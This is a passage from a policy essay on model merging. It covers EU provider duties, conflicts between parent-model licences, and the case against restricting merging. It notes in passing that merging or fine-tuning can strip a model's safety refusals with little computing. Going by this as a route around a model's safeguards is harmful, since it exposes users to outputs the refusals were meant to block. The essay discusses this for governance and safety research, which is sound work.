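Under the guidelines, a site that hosts a model is not its provider. A person who develops a model and uploads it to somebody else's site is the provider. So the site hosting an ordinary merge has no duties as its provider, and in most cases neither does the person who made the merge.

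Some responsibility stays with the developer of the original model. The Commission reasons that a developer can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third threshold will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, and merges are among the smallest. A developer whose open-weight model has systemic risk should therefore probably cover merging in its risk assessment. Most base models that hobbyists merge are too small for this duty to apply.

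The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking these rules since 2 August 2026, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It expects to revise the guidelines as technology changes. A computing threshold is easy to check but poorly measures what merging does, because a merge can greatly change a model's refusals with almost no computing. The Commission could add a second trigger based on behaviour, such as a large drop in the safe-response rate of a model with systemic risk. This would also cover harmful fine-tuning, which usually uses far less than a third of the original computing.

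### When the parents' licences conflict

A merge may have to follow the licence of every parent, and sometimes those licences conflict. Suppose one parent's licence forbids commercial use, while another has a copyleft licence that allows it and requires the merge to keep the same terms. Publishing the merge under the copyleft licence would break the first licence, and adding a ban on commercial use would break the second. The person making the merge could ask one of the developers for permission or choose another parent, as Akiba and colleagues did for one of their maths models.

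Many conflicts are easier to resolve. If one parent's licence requires only credit and another's also forbids certain uses, the uploader of the merge can give credit and pass on the restrictions. The usual failure is that uploaders don't pass on the restrictions, as the drift towards looser licences suggests. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for open-source terms outweighs the pressure to comply. They also cite a study by Duan and colleagues that tracked copyleft violations among the derivatives in a set of about 15,000 models.

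A model's licence can also affect its provider's duties in the EU. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission, a licence that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users doesn't qualify as open source. A licence with a narrow ban on uses that threaten public safety can still qualify for the exemption. If the maker of a merge counts as a provider, they could therefore lose the exemption because one parent model has a non-commercial licence.

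A hosting site could catch the simplest licence conflicts automatically, because its tags already include licences and declared parents. The site could show a warning when someone uploads a merge labelled with a permissive licence and a parent model's licence forbids commercial use. The check would have to follow the lineage back to the base model, because it would miss a conflict if an earlier uploader had given the parent the wrong licence.

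### The case for leaving merging free

Merging makes research possible for people who can't afford large training runs. Someone with a gaming graphics card can search for a good merge, and a university group can study how skills and refusals combine without training a model from scratch. Casper and colleagues list wider research and less concentration of power among the main benefits of open weights, and cite independent safety studies of DeepSeek R1 as an example. Many of the studies that showed how merging weakens refusals also depended on researchers being free to merge public models.

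Merging also helps speakers of languages that large developers serve less well. Developers used evolutionary merging to make models that do maths in Japanese and other languages, without creating new maths training data in each language. A rule that required permission for every merge would affect small language communities more than large companies, which can train their own specialist models and merge them privately.

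Merging can also restore refusals that fine-tuning has accidentally weakened. A ban on merging would remove one of the least compute-intensive ways to do this, while people who want to remove refusals could still do so by fine-tuning.

A ban would also be very hard to enforce, since people can merge small models offline on a laptop. It would mainly stop people who follow the rules, including those who publish their recipes and make merges easier to trace.

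These are good reasons not to restrict merging in general, but they don't justify publishing merges without information about them. Naming the parents takes a minute, and a basic refusal test of a small model costs little. A site could require both once a merge passes a certain number of downloads, which would exempt private experiments and most hobby projects. Stricter rules would be easier to justify if a merge succeeded at a dangerous task that all its parents failed. Even then, restricting the parents that supplied the dangerous skills would make more sense than restricting merging itself.
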